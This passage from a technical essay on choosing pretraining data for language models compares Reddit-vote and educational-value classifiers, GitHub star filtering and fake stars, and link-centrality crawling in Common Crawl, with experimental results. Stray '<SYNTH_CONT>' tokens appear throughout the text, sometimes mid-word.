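On the Core tests, all three older choices did worse than using no classifier, and the pages chosen purely by Reddit votes did worst. The differences between neighbouring rows may be partly chance, because Li and colleagues could not repeat runs often enough to measure how much results vary. The 6.3-point gap between the top and bottom rows is more convincing.

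Both of those rows involve Reddit votes, so votes alone can't explain the gap. The form of the text is a more likely explanation. The DCLM examples are all questions or requests followed by answers, and many of the tests consist of questions, whereas OpenWebText2 is largely news and blog posts. The comparison doesn't show how much the votes add, because it includes no classifier trained on randomly chosen ELI5 answers.

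With these examples, stricter filtering raised the Core score, from 38.7 when keeping the top 20% of pages to 39.8 for the top 15% and 41.0 for the top 10%. The harm from strict filtering in the earlier experiment may therefore have come more from the examples used there than from the strictness.

The classifier's scores mean little for text unlike anything in its examples. Ostendorff found that it gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts a median of 0.0005. Both its good and its bad examples were mostly in English, so it probably never learned to tell good text from bad in other languages. Li and colleagues protected their own corpus by removing non-English pages with a separate filter, but a developer who used the classifier on a multilingual crawl without such a filter would get a skewed selection.

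### Open corpora in 2025 and 2026

The main alternative is to have a language model rate a sample of pages for educational value, without using votes or links, and then train a smaller classifier to predict the ratings. FineWeb-Edu made this approach well known in 2024. According to *Enhancing Multilingual LLM Pretraining with Model Based Data Selection* (2025), models trained on 38 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of the filtered text performed about as well as models trained on 350 billion tokens of unfiltered text.

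Ostendorff's October 2026 overview of current practice includes both kinds of classifier. FineWeb-Edu and JQL-Edu, which covers more than 35 languages, select for educational value. Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers, one of them for educational value, and GneissWeb uses several that detect particular topics. The overview also lists the DCLM classifier, which uses Reddit answers as examples. Ostendorff says that, apart from lists of blocked domains, examples taken from social networks are the only link-related signal in production pipelines.

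Li and colleagues name Nemotron-CC and Olmo 2 among the projects that have built on the DCLM benchmark or its methods. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model released late that year, reports that the model's Common Crawl processing essentially follows DCLM's. Its developers started with 252.6 billion documents and had 38.7 billion left after blocking some web addresses and applying hand-written rules and an English filter. They could have followed the same steps with different examples of good text, so the similarity alone doesn't establish that Reddit votes influenced Olmo 3's training data.

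Model-written ratings have not clearly beaten the DCLM classifier. Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on about 280 billion tokens from each corpus. The DCLM model scored 50.8% on MMLU and the FineWeb-Edu model scored 37.3%, but the two performed about equally when tested with other software that scores MMLU answers differently. The corpora also differ in ways other than their classifiers. There is currently a reasonable case for either method, and developers can combine them.

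### News, essays and prize-winning books

Gururangan and colleagues ran the main test of whether the classifiers agree with expert judgement, which none of the earlier results show. They rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from its published description, using equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and books as good examples and a 2019 crawl as bad ones. On new text, the rebuilt filter distinguished the two groups with 91.7% accuracy. They then compared its scores with outside judgements of three kinds of writing.

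For news, they scored about 9,900 articles from outlets that a fact-checking site rated as highly factual and 7,700 from outlets that it rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high. With samples this large, that p-value means that the shares of articles passing the filter would differ by at most about two percentage points between the two groups, wherever the developer set the cut-off. The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish true stories, but this is unlikely to explain why the gap is so small.

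The essays were 12,100 answers from the Test of English as a Foreign Language, and trained readers had graded them. The grades correlated with the filter's scores at only 0.12. If grades and scores were jointly normal, the filter would pick the better of two essays 54% of the time. The essay's topic affected the filter's scores far more. Relative to the baseline topic, scores were 67 percentage points higher for essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are, and 2 points lower for essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Travel essays tend to describe personal experiences, which are rarer in news and encyclopaedias.

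Topic accounts for about 70% of the variation in the filter's essay scores. If grades were similar across topics, removing this variation would raise the correlation from 0.12 to about 0.22, so the filter may be somewhat better at comparing essays on the same topic. But a web filter has to compare pages on every subject, so 0.12 is the more relevant figure.

Gururangan and colleagues used the filter to score books that had won a Pulitzer Prize. It rated the winning poetry and plays lower than the winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than amateur fan fiction. Some of the winning books came from Books3, the collection that supplied the filter's good examples.

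These results show that the filter can't rank competent writing by accuracy, grade or literary merit. Its original purpose was to remove the garbled text and boilerplate that fill much of a crawl, and the results barely test that, because news articles, exam essays and published books contain very little of either. The filter's good examples also included Wikipedia and books, so Reddit voters are only partly responsible for its preferences.

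### School newspapers

Gururangan and colleagues also examined whose writing the filter scores highly. They collected 910,000 articles from the online newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, and for 968 of the schools they compared the articles' average score with facts about the school and its area. Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas.

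Each effect is small when the others are held constant. The score is about one percentage point higher where local house prices are double, the school is four times as large, the share of adults with degrees is 17 percentage points higher, or the county is 14 points more urban. All the school characteristics together account for only 14% of the variation in scores between schools. But a filter applies the same preference to every page, and the small advantages add up for a large school in a rich city.

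Subject and style had larger effects. In a sample of 10,000 opinion articles, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sports scored 25 points higher. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5.

Nobody rated the school articles for quality, which limits what the comparison can prove. Newspapers at well-funded schools may have more teachers to edit them and may be better written. In that case the filter's scores would be partly accurate, and the unfairness would come from how schools are funded. The large effect of subject is harder to defend this way, because an article about an election isn't inherently better than one about a restaurant.

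Lucy and colleagues confirmed the importance of topic on a much larger scale. They retrained the same classifier separately on four sets of good examples: the GPT-3 mixture, OpenWebText alone, Wikipedia alone, and pages that Wikipedia cites. They then scored pages from 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, which often revealed the owner's interests, occupation and country. Some classifiers filtered largely by topic, and the topics they kept most often depended on the examples, so they removed pages by people in different occupations at different rates.

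Dropping Reddit votes would not in itself make a filter neutral, because filters that use no examples also remove some kinds of page more than others. Hand-written rules developed for Gopher, a DeepMind model, removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from sites about fashion. Lucy and colleagues examined subjects, occupations and places rather than accuracy or merit, so the evidence on news, essays and prizes still comes from the 2022 study.

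### GitHub stars and code

Code provides a cleaner test of popularity as a signal, because model developers can filter directly by popularity, without a classifier, and can check a model's output by running it. The usual signal is the number of stars on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Users star a repository (a project and its files) to bookmark it or show appreciation. In a survey for *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), 73% of 791 developers said they considered stars before using or contributing to a project. Some earlier training sets, including the Pile, also selected code by stars.

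Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this practice in *SantaCoder*, as part of BigCode, an open project to build language models for code. Their baseline was 268 GB of Java, JavaScript and Python, already cleaned and stripped of near-duplicates. The star filter kept only files from repositories with at least five stars. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on each version, using the same settings and 118 billion training tokens. For HumanEval and MBPP, which are sets of short programming problems, the table gives the chance of at least one correct solution in 100 attempts. The last row shows how often a model exactly restored a line removed from a program.

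| | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, before and after the filter | 110 → 36 GB | 83 → 21 GB | 76 → 27 GB |
| HumanEval | 35% → 30% | 33% → 30% | 36% → 31% |
| MBPP | 54% → 49% | 64% → 59% | 67% → 63% |
| Restoring a missing line | 64% → 54% | 61% → 57% | 42% → 37% |

The star filter lowered every result in the table. Python results fell even though Python's share of the training code rose from 28% to 32%. The filter's model scored slightly above the baseline only on a task outside the table, writing short descriptions of Python functions, which Ben Allal and colleagues attribute to the larger share of Python. Two other filters, one that removed further near-duplicates and one that required a reasonable amount of commentary in the code, mostly gave small improvements on the programming problems.

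The simplest explanation for the drop is that the filter removed more than two thirds of the code. At roughly three characters per token, the model would have gone through the starred code about four times during training, compared with little more than once for the full set. A model learns less from repeated text than from new text. But the star-filtered model fell behind early in training, when repetition should hardly have mattered, so Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that the starred code was also of lower quality for training. They did not report a third model trained on a random 83 GB, which would have settled the question.

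If the starred code was less useful, that is probably because stars don't measure the code itself. People star a project because it solves a problem for them, and most probably never read its files. All the files in a repository share one star count, just as the pages of a web host share one centrality score, so a carefully written function and a throwaway script are rated the same. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Many of these are probably small personal projects and coursework, whose code resembles the test problems more than the code inside a popular web framework does.

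Ben Allal and colleagues used the near-duplicate and comment filters, which had worked best, for their final model and left out the star filter. BigCode's next model, StarCoder (2023), was also trained without a minimum number of stars. Its developers instead labeled the start of some training files with the repository's approximate star count. This lets a model learn how popular and unpopular code differ while keeping both in the training data.

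### Bought stars

GitHub stars can also be bought. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched the records of 326 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024 for two signs of fraud. One was an account that starred a single repository and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts that starred the same ten or more repositories, with at least half of the group starring each repository within 30 days. This second sign relies on timing because sellers can vary the accounts' behaviour but still have to deliver the stars on time.

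The search found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories that had apparently been promoted by fake-star campaigns. Some of these repositories may have been flagged wrongly, but 90% of them were gone from GitHub when the researchers checked, compared with 5% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. The search also found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. In July 2024, the worst month, 17% of all repositories that gained at least 50 stars were flagged as having fake-star campaigns.

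Bought stars probably don't explain SantaCoder's result, because the code it was trained on dates from 2022 or earlier and star-buying campaigns surged only in 2024. Bought stars would be a greater problem for a developer who used a star filter today. Sellers usually offer them in batches of 50 or 100, so even the smallest batch is ten times SantaCoder's threshold of five stars. Hao He and colleagues conclude that most of the campaigns promoted malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. A star filter would favour these repositories over honest projects with no stars.

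About 84% of the repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days, so a developer who collects code only from older projects would avoid most of them. The repositories that survived are harder to exclude. About one in six of those that the researchers classified by hand concerned AI, and many of these held code for academic papers or start-up products. Their star counts are no longer evidence of quality, though the code may be good.

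The campaigns had much less effect on GitHub's list of trending repositories than on raw star counts. Of the 18,617 repositories involved, He and colleagues found only 78 on the list, although their records of it covered just five programming languages.

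## Link centrality tested as a way to choose pretraining pages

Reddit votes and Wikipedia references affect a corpus through the classifier that filters it, but links affect it before any filtering, because Common Crawl, the main public source of web text, uses them to decide which pages to fetch. According to a count cited on Common Crawl's *About* page, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data.

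### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl has addresses for far more pages than it can fetch. When Baack interviewed its director and main crawl engineer in 2023 for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), its database held 25 billion addresses and each crawl stopped at about three billion pages. For some years it had relied mostly on lists of addresses donated by companies. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost entirely by harmonic centrality, which is highest for sites that the rest of the web can reach in few clicks. The link graph behind these scores has 240.4 million hosts and 3.7 billion links between them in the release described in Common Crawl's *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs May, June, and July 2026* (2026).

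Common Crawl computes a score for each domain and gives it to every page on that domain. It raises the scores of pages that are new or that it has not visited for a while, then fetches high-scoring pages until it fills the month's quota. Central domains are therefore more likely to appear in a crawl, and to have more pages in it. About half of the addresses in each crawl were also in an earlier one, partly because domains such as Wikipedia always score high.

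Factors other than link centrality also affect which pages Common Crawl collects. According to its statistics page, highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented because the crawler obeys sites' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers. Facebook has blocked the crawler for years, and the *New York Times* now does too.

The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would probably be lower in quality, because it would reach lower-ranked pages. If that is right, centrality should also help a developer choose training data. Researchers have tested this by training models on pages chosen by centrality and by comparing centrality with scores from text classifiers.

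### Five bands of PageRank

DCLM, whose classifier was trained partly on Reddit answers, ran an early training test of PageRank in 2024. Its researchers took web text that had already passed hand-written rules and looked up the PageRank of each page's host in Common Crawl's graph. They divided the pages into five bands by PageRank, trained a model on each band, and trained another on a sample from all five. The models had about 1.4 billion parameters. The Core score is again an average over 22 tests, scaled so that guessing gives 0.

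| Training pages | Core |
|---|---|
| All five bands together | 27.8 |
| Highest PageRank | 26.1 |
| Second band | 27.3 |
| Third band | 26.6 |
| Fourth band | 26.3 |
| Lowest PageRank | 27.1 |

No single PageRank band scored higher than the sample drawn from all five, and the band with the highest PageRank scored lowest. Scores didn't rise or fall steadily with PageRank, so the result gives no reason to prefer hosts with low PageRank either. In the same setting, the project's text classifier raised the Core score to 30.2.

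The mixture of central and obscure hosts did better than all five bands, but this is weak evidence that mixing them is better than using either alone. If the six training sets were equally good, the mixture would still come first by chance one time in six.

### Crawling in order of links

The DCLM researchers chose among pages that a crawler had already fetched. In *Craw4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested whether links could help a crawler decide which pages to fetch next. They used a collection of 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index, with the links between them, and simulated crawls that started from the same 10,000 random pages. At each step, the crawler collected the links on the pages it had just fetched, scored each new page, and fetched the 10,000 highest-scoring pages. Each crawl stopped at 20 million pages.

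Yu and colleagues compared three crawlers, which scored pages by in-degree (the number of links to a page), at random, or with the DCLM text classifier. They trained a 411-million-parameter model on each crawler's set of 20 million pages. They also had the random and in-degree crawlers each fetch 40 million pages and keep the half that the classifier rated higher. The table gives each model's Core score as a percentage of the score of an ideal model, which trained on pages that the classifier rated in the top tenth of the whole collection.

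| How the crawler chose pages | 20 million fetched, all kept | 40 million fetched, best half kept |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 95.3% | |
| Random order | 78.1% | 87.7% |
| In-degree | 69.5% | 83.3% |

Crawling by in-degree did worse than crawling in random order, even though the simulated in-degree crawler had the advantage of knowing every page's true in-degree. A real crawler can only count links from pages it has already seen. The random crawler also somewhat favored well-linked pages, because it found pages by following links and a page with many links turns up sooner. Yu and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per crawl, so the exact gap is uncertain, but in-degree also did worse with 40 million pages.

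The gap shrinks as the crawlers fetch more pages than the model uses. The random crawler's average accuracy over the 23 tests was 1.4 percentage points higher than the in-degree crawler's when they kept every page, but only 0.2 points higher when they fetched four times as many pages as the model used. Developers usually discard more than nine tenths of a crawl, so crawling by links is probably less of a disadvantage for them than the 69.5% figure implies.

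Yu and colleagues estimate that the in-degree crawler would need 96 million pages to match the classifier's result with 20 million, so they claim that the classifier needs only 21% as many pages. But a crawler guided by a classifier must download a page before scoring it, and including the pages downloaded only for scoring raises the figure to 48%.

Ostendorff reports a correlation of about −0.11 between in-degree and the classifier's score. Under the assumptions used earlier for pairs of items, the page with more links has the higher score 46% of the time, slightly worse than chance. However, a crawler that fetches 20 million of 900 million pages works at the high end of the in-degree range, where the relation may be worse. A model would learn little from millions of pages like the legal notices and copied manuals in Thelwall's rankings, but it is unknown whether such pages filled the in-degree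 crawl.

### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) looked for a better way to use centrality after a crawl. Their method, WebGraphMix, combines pages from the most central hosts with pages from the most peripheral ones. They expected a model to learn widely reusable patterns from the central hosts and specialised facts from the peripheral ones.

The researchers mainly used betweenness centrality, which is based on the shortest chains of links from one host to another. For every pair of hosts, it takes the share of these chains that pass through a given host, then adds up the shares. Facebook, Google and YouTube have very high betweenness, while the sites of a dance-film company and an amateur writer have very low betweenness. The researchers also tried Katz centrality, which counts all chains of links that lead to a host and gives longer chains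 less weight. It resembles PageRank but doesn't divide a host's weight among its outgoing links. Computing both scores for 13.9 million hosts took only hours on at most four graphics processors and needed no labelled examples.

The researchers started from a web corpus that others had already cleaned and deduplicated. They gave every page its host's score, selected pages in several ways, and trained models of two sizes. The table shows average accuracy over 23 tests, without the rescaling that DCLM's Core score uses.

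| Training pages | 1.4 billion parameters | 412 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.8 | 32.5 |
| Most central by a score similar to PageRank | 39.6 | |
| Most central by betweenness | 39.4 | 31.1 |
| Most peripheral by betweenness | 40.0 | 31.6 |
| Half central, half peripheral by betweenness | 41.4 | 31.5 |
| Highest scores from the DCLM text classifier | 42.3 | 34.5 |
| Half central, half peripheral, with classifier scores | 43.8 | |

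In the larger model, choosing central pages was no better than choosing at random, which agrees with DCLM's result for PageRank. Compared with random pages, mixing the two extremes improved the larger model by 1.6 points but made the smaller model one point worse. The best mixture for the smaller model took a quarter of its pages from hosts with high Katz centrality and gained only 0.1 points.

Badoni and colleagues suggest that small models lack the capacity to use what the two kinds of host offer, and that the gain may grow with size. Chance could also produce the pattern. They tried six mixtures at the larger size and adopted the one that scored highest on the same tests. The best of several noisy results is usually due partly to luck.

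More than half of the 1.6-point gain comes from three of the 23 tests. Accuracy rose from 24.1% to 31.8% on commonsense questions with five choices, from 15.8% to 23.1% on completing sequences of brackets, and from 21.3% to 27.0% on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam. Guessing would score 20% on the commonsense questions, and results on them vary without much pattern. The model trained on pages the classifier chose scored only 21.9% on these questions, although it was better overall, and the one trained on pages chosen by PageRank scored 29.2%.

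The effects of central and peripheral hosts are somewhat more informative when separated by kind of test. Each cell in the next table gives the larger model's change relative to training on random pages, in percentage points, first for betweenness and then for Katz centrality.

| Kind of test | Only central hosts | Only peripheral hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Science and factual knowledge | −0.3, +0.2 | +1.2, +1.1 |
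| Common sense | −0.6, −1.2 | +0.1, +0.5 |
| Symbolic reasoning | +0.9, +1.4 | +0.8, +1.2 |
| Reading comprehension | −0.8, −2.4 | −1.0, +0.7 |
| Language understanding | −0.7, −0.8 | −0.4, +0.3 |

Peripheral hosts helped with factual knowledge under both measures, as the researchers had expected. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the model trained on random pages scored 15.3%. Models trained only on central hosts scored 10.1% and 12.0%, and those trained only on peripheral hosts scored 14.5% and 16.5%. Central hosts helped with symbolic reasoning, which includes the bracket test and tracing the steps of simple algorithms, but peripheral hosts helped almost as much. There is therefore only weak evidence that central hosts have a distinct benefit, and better evidence that training only on them makes a model worse at some tasks.

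The highest score, 43.8, came from combining betweenness with the text classifier. All 18 combinations the researchers report for the larger model beat the classifier alone, by 0.5 to 1.5 points. These comparisons are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because all 18 use the same classifier-only result. If that score was low by chance, every combination would look good.

The published formula also gives centrality very little influence. It converts a host's score s into exp(s − m), where m is the highest score of any host. Facebook has the highest betweenness in the examples, 0.198, while most hosts have less than 0.00001. Facebook therefore gets 1, Wikipedia gets 0.84, and most hosts get 0.82. The classifier's scores, converted the same way, can range from 0.37 to 1, so multiplying or dividing the two scores ranks most pages almost exactly as the classifier alone would. If the researchers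 applied the formula as printed, links can explain little of the 1.5-point gain. Consistent with this, choosing pages for the smaller model by the product of the two scores gave 34.5, the same as the classifier alone.

### Which hosts to fetch

Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, compared centrality with classifier scores on a much larger sample of hosts. The study used ten classifiers to score each of three million pages from 532,628 hosts in the February and March 2024 crawl. Ostendorff trained no language models. In this study, a "high-quality" page is one that a classifier scores above some threshold.

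On a smaller set of 462,494 pages, the DCLM classifier's scores correlated at −0.46 with those of Nemotron's quality classifier, so pages that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Whether centrality appears to track quality therefore depends on the classifier used.

Ostendorff tested centrality as a way to choose hosts by simulating crawlers that took hosts in a set order and fetched their pages until they reached a limit of a tenth of all pages. Ordering hosts by harmonic centrality collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as random order, depending on the classifier, and did worse than random with the DCLM classifier. An ideal crawler, given each host's share of high-scoring pages in advance, collected between 4.0 and 8.0 times as many as random order. PageRank gave similar results to harmonic centrality, with 0.73 times as many high-scoring pages as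 random order for the DCLM classifier and about 1.5 times as many for two others.

A correlation of only about 0.2 would produce the gain of 1.8 times if centrality and quality were jointly normal and the high-scoring pages were the best tenth. Under the same assumptions, a correlation of about −0.1 would produce the loss. Ostendorff measured similar correlations directly. Harmonic centrality's correlations with twelve classifiers, two of them multilingual, ranged from −0.09 to 0.21, and ten were positive. Noise in the host scores can't explain such low values, because with about five pages per host and half of the variation between hosts, a signal could reach a correlation of up to about 0.9.

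### The effect of language

Part of the disagreement between classifiers comes from language. As noted earlier, the DCLM classifier gives non-English hosts much higher scores than English ones, and English hosts tend to be more central. As a result, centrality and score can be positively correlated within each language but negatively correlated across all hosts. Suppose two non-English hosts have centralities of 1 and 2 and scores of 0.28 and 0.30, and two English hosts have centralities of 3 and 4 and scores of 0.0004 and 0.0006. The more central host in each language has the higher score, but the rank correlation across all four hosts is −0.6.

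A much milder form of the same reversal appears in Ostendorff's data. The table gives correlations, across about 28,000 hosts, between a host's harmonic centrality and the typical score of its pages.

| Classifier | All hosts | English hosts | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | −0.083 | 0.064 | 0.017 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.122 | 0.237 | 0.023 |
| Nemotron quality | 0.167 | 0.127 | 0.012 |

Nemotron's classifier has the opposite bias and gives English hosts higher scores, so mixing languages makes its correlation with centrality higher than it is in either group. The way the classifiers treat languages accounts for much of the difference in the first column, where centrality looks harmful by one classifier's standard and mildly useful by another's.

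Among English hosts, the scores of all twelve classifiers correlated positively with centrality. Two multilingual classifiers, which should be better judges of non-English pages, had correlations of 0.14 and 0.19 among non-English hosts. Centrality therefore seems to predict the classifiers' scores, but only very weakly. Even with the correlation of 0.237, the more central of two English hosts would be the one the classifier scored higher only about 58% of the time.

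Ostendorff suggests that language partly explains the earlier negative findings. But language can't explain why crawling by in-degree did so badly in *Craw4LLM*, because that collection was entirely in English. DCLM's researchers had also removed non-English pages before they formed their bands. The unit of measurement may better explain the *Craw4LLM* result. *Craw4LLM* measured in-degree for each page, so its crawl could favour a much-linked legal notice over the articles on the same site, whereas Ostendorff gave each host a single centrality score.

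For the DCLM bands, Ostendorff suggests that combining hosts from different top-level domains, such as .edu and .com, hides a positive relation within each domain. The study's figures give this limited support. The correlation between harmonic centrality and the DCLM classifier's scores was −0.10 among academic sites, −0.03 among .com and .net sites, and 0.05 among government sites. Non-English hosts may also have lowered some of these correlations.

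Controlling for language might not improve a crawl, because a crawler with a small budget takes only the most central hosts, and these include both high- and low-scoring sites. Ostendorff didn't test whether ranking hosts within each language would collect more high-scoring pages.

### How deeply to crawl a host

A page's host is a good predictor of its score. For the ten classifiers, between 43% and 62% of the variation in scores is between hosts, and the rest is between pages on the same host. If half of the variation is between hosts, a perfect host score would correlate at about 0.7 with the scores of single pages, compared with 0.32 in the earlier example of university departments. Scoring whole hosts is therefore a reasonable shortcut, but centrality is a poor way to score them.

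Sampling a few pages from a host predicts the quality of its other pages better than link centrality does. Ostendorff compared the share of high-scoring pages in a small sample from each host with the share among the host's other pages. The correlation was 0.53 for samples of three pages and 0.57 for five, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. Part of this consistency may come from a shared language or page template, since classifiers respond to both, but that doesn't matter if the crawler is only meant to collect high-scoring pages.

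Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from every host, scores them, and uses the rest of its budget on the hosts with the best samples. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as a crawler that went equally deep everywhere. The advantage fell to 1.7 times with larger budgets, where both crawlers fetched much of what was available. Going deeper into central hosts was barely better than going equally deep everywhere. The sampling method also avoids the main drawback of the classifier-led crawl in *Craw4LLM*, since it scores three pages per host instead of every page it might fetch.

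All the simulated crawlers chose from pages that Common Crawl had already fetched. These pages may be a less reliable guide to the pages it did not fetch. A live crawler would also have to wait for slow servers and deal with pages that change.

### Pages that Common Crawl leaves behind

Ostendorff also checked whether Common Crawl's real crawler fetches a larger share of the pages on better hosts. Across 5.65 million hosts in the early 2024 crawl, the share of a host's known pages that had been fetched had a correlation of −0.08 with the share of fetched pages that passed the GneissWeb quality filter. In six crawls from 2021 to 2024, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to −0.15. With other classifiers, it was at most 0.07 in absolute value, so the result doesn't depend on GneissWeb's definition of quality.

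If unfetched pages are as good as the fetched pages on the same host, the early 2024 crawl left out about 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. About 62% of these pages were on 6.5% of the hosts. National and regional news sites and scholarly repositories were common among these hosts, and sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of the missing pages.

This comparison is only an indirect test of centrality. Coverage is a percentage, so a newspaper with a million known pages can have low coverage and still supply thousands of pages to the crawl. Limits on how often the crawler visits a server also lower coverage of large sites. The comparison does show that Common Crawl doesn't collect a larger share of pages from the sites where classifiers find the best text. It was designed to provide a broad sample of the web for many kinds of users, not to favor those sites.

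A study of mathematics pages supports the idea that useful text lies deeper in hosts that Common Crawl already visits. In *Data Scout*, Garg, Zahid and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 4,816 search queries about mathematics and ran them through Google. They sampled pages from each host in the results and crawled only the hosts where a classifier rated at least 10% of the sampled pages as good mathematical text. Of 1,000 addresses drawn from their crawl, 63.2% had never appeared in Common Crawl, but only 3.3% were on hosts that Common Crawl had never visited.

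Garg and colleagues also checked that their pages were useful for training. They further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 1.9 billion tokens from their crawl, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 25.6% to 28.7%. The same amount of text from FineMath, a corpus filtered from Common Crawl, raised it to 28.8%. Since most of the new pages were missing from Common Crawl, the missing pages were probably about as useful as the ones it had, although the researchers didn't train on them separately.

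They also measured how sharply topics change between hosts. When the crawler stayed on its starting host, such as cs.cmu.edu, 28.5% of the pages were good mathematical text, compared with 1.3% on other hosts of the same organisation, such as other addresses ending in cmu.edu. Baack reports that Common Crawl computes harmonic centrality for whole domains. Both kinds of host therefore get the same score and would have the same priority.

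### Discovery, spam and variety

Centrality may still be useful for finding pages, even if it is poor at ranking them. Crawlers find new pages by following links, and a directory with little text of its own can lead to hundreds of good sites. Ostendorff's simulations did not measure this benefit, because they used a fixed set of pages and counted only the scores of the pages fetched.

Links can also help discovery by showing which pages resemble each other. Yu and colleagues found that pages with high classifier scores tend to link to other high-scoring pages, and that some of this similarity remains between pages two clicks apart. *Neural Prioritisation for Web Crawling* (2025) uses this tendency to predict an unseen page's quality from the pages that link to it. This is closer to TrustRank than to in-degree, because links from pages that have already scored well count for more.

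The mathematics crawl also depended partly on links, because its starting points came from Google's rankings. This is some evidence that popularity can lead a crawler to good hosts, as long as another criterion determines how many pages to take from each. It also makes the 3.3% figure weak evidence about hosts that neither Google nor Common Crawl ranks highly.

None of these experiments properly tests the director's claim that lower-ranked pages are mostly junk. The pages in *Craw4LLM* came from a search engine's index, which had presumably left out much of the spam. DCLM's researchers and Badoni and colleagues used text that had passed cleaning rules, and Ostendorff used pages that Common Crawl had fetched with the help of centrality. If centrality is useful mainly for keeping out the worst pages, range restriction would make it look useless in these experiments, because those pages had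 already been excluded. A fair test would be to fetch a random sample of the billions of addresses that Common Crawl knows but hasn't visited, and compare those pages with the ones it chose.

Links probably help with spam. The crawl engineer told Baack that harmonic centrality avoids spam better than other centrality measures do, and Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which links and text together detected spam better than text alone. But centrality isn't sufficient, because large groups of advertising pages that link to one another can trap the crawler. Common Crawl's staff watch for these groups and intervene manually.

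Website owners also have a growing reason to manipulate their harmonic centrality scores. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data for AI Ranking* (Burns, 2026) describes marketing consultants who check their clients' scores in the hope of appearing more often in training data. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, says that one link from a site near the centre of the web could raise a site's score more than dozens of links from isolated sites.

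Ranking hosts by centrality reduces variety. In Ostendorff's simulation, the most central hosts came from 223 top-level domains, compared with 422 for hosts in random order. Baack argues that the method makes Common Crawl less likely to include communities with little presence online, and notes that most of its text is already English. A crawler that follows a classifier could also reduce variety, since it would neglect the languages and kinds of writing that the classifier scores poorly.

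A developer could instead use centrality to spread the selection across bands of hosts, taking a fixed share of pages from each band and using a classifier to choose pages within it. Ostendorff suggests grouping hosts this way for sampling but didn't test it. The closest evidence comes from *Hubs or Fringes*, where a half-and-half mixture helped one model and hurt the other, and from the DCLM experiment, where a sample from all five bands beat each band alone.

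## Whether the pages people judge good are the pages that help a model

Researchers mostly compare links, votes and citations with the opinions of people who read the items. For a developer choosing pretraining data, those comparisons matter only if the pages experts prefer also make better models. If they don't, the developer could end up with poor training data by relying on a signal that closely matches expert judgement, or could reject a useful signal because it doesn't match.

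### Correlations do not chain

If links agree with expert judgement, and expert judgement agrees with training usefulness, it is tempting to conclude that links must be at least a little useful for choosing training data. But two correlations only set limits on the third. If they are a and b, the correlation between links and usefulness can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

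With a and b both 0.5, this is 0.25 plus or minus 0.75, which gives the range from −0.5 to 1 mentioned earlier.

The formula comes from geometry. If each measurement is drawn as an arrow, the correlation between two measurements is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so a correlation of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. If links and usefulness each lie 60 degrees from expert judgement, they may lie on the same side of it and coincide, which gives a correlation of 1, or lie on opposite sides, 120 degrees apart, which gives a correlation of −0.5.

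Suppose experts give equal weight to how polished a page is and how unusual its content is, while links follow only the polish and a model gains only from the unusual content. If polished pages tend to have ordinary content, so that polish and unusualness correlate at −0.5, then links and usefulness to the model each correlate at 0.5 with the experts' scores but at −0.5 with each other.

If links have a correlation of a with expert judgement, and expert judgement has a correlation of b with usefulness, links are certain to correlate positively with usefulness only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If a is 0.3, b would have to be more than 0.95. A milder assumption is that links have no relation to usefulness among pages that experts rate equally. The correlation between links and usefulness is then a × b, or 0.25 when both are 0.5, and choosing between two pages by their links would give the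 more useful one 58% of the time. Testing that assumption requires training models.

The same limits apply to classifier scores. Ostendorff found a correlation of 0.24 between harmonic centrality and FineWeb-Edu's scores among English hosts. Even if those scores had a correlation of 0.5 with usefulness, centrality's correlation with usefulness could be anywhere from −0.72 to 0.96.

### Volunteer ratings and DCLM's filters

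The DCLM project tested whether filters that agree with people produce better training sets. Li and colleagues asked 16 unpaid volunteers, all AI graduate students or professors, to rate 499 random web pages that had already passed hand-written rules and deduplication. Three people marked each page good or bad "in terms of their usefulness for LLM training". The instructions told them to consider the tests the model would be evaluated on, whether the page would help with everyday requests such as writing a letter or cooking a dish, and whether it contained anything harmful. The examples they saw included a noodle recipe and a clumsy article on the pros and cons of travel guides, both labeled good, and the schedule of a telephone prayer line, labeled bad.

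All three raters agreed on 281 of the pages, and pairs of raters agreed 71% of the time on average. Chance alone would produce at least 50% agreement, so the reliability of a single rating was at most about 0.42, a little lower than that of a NeurIPS reviewer's score.

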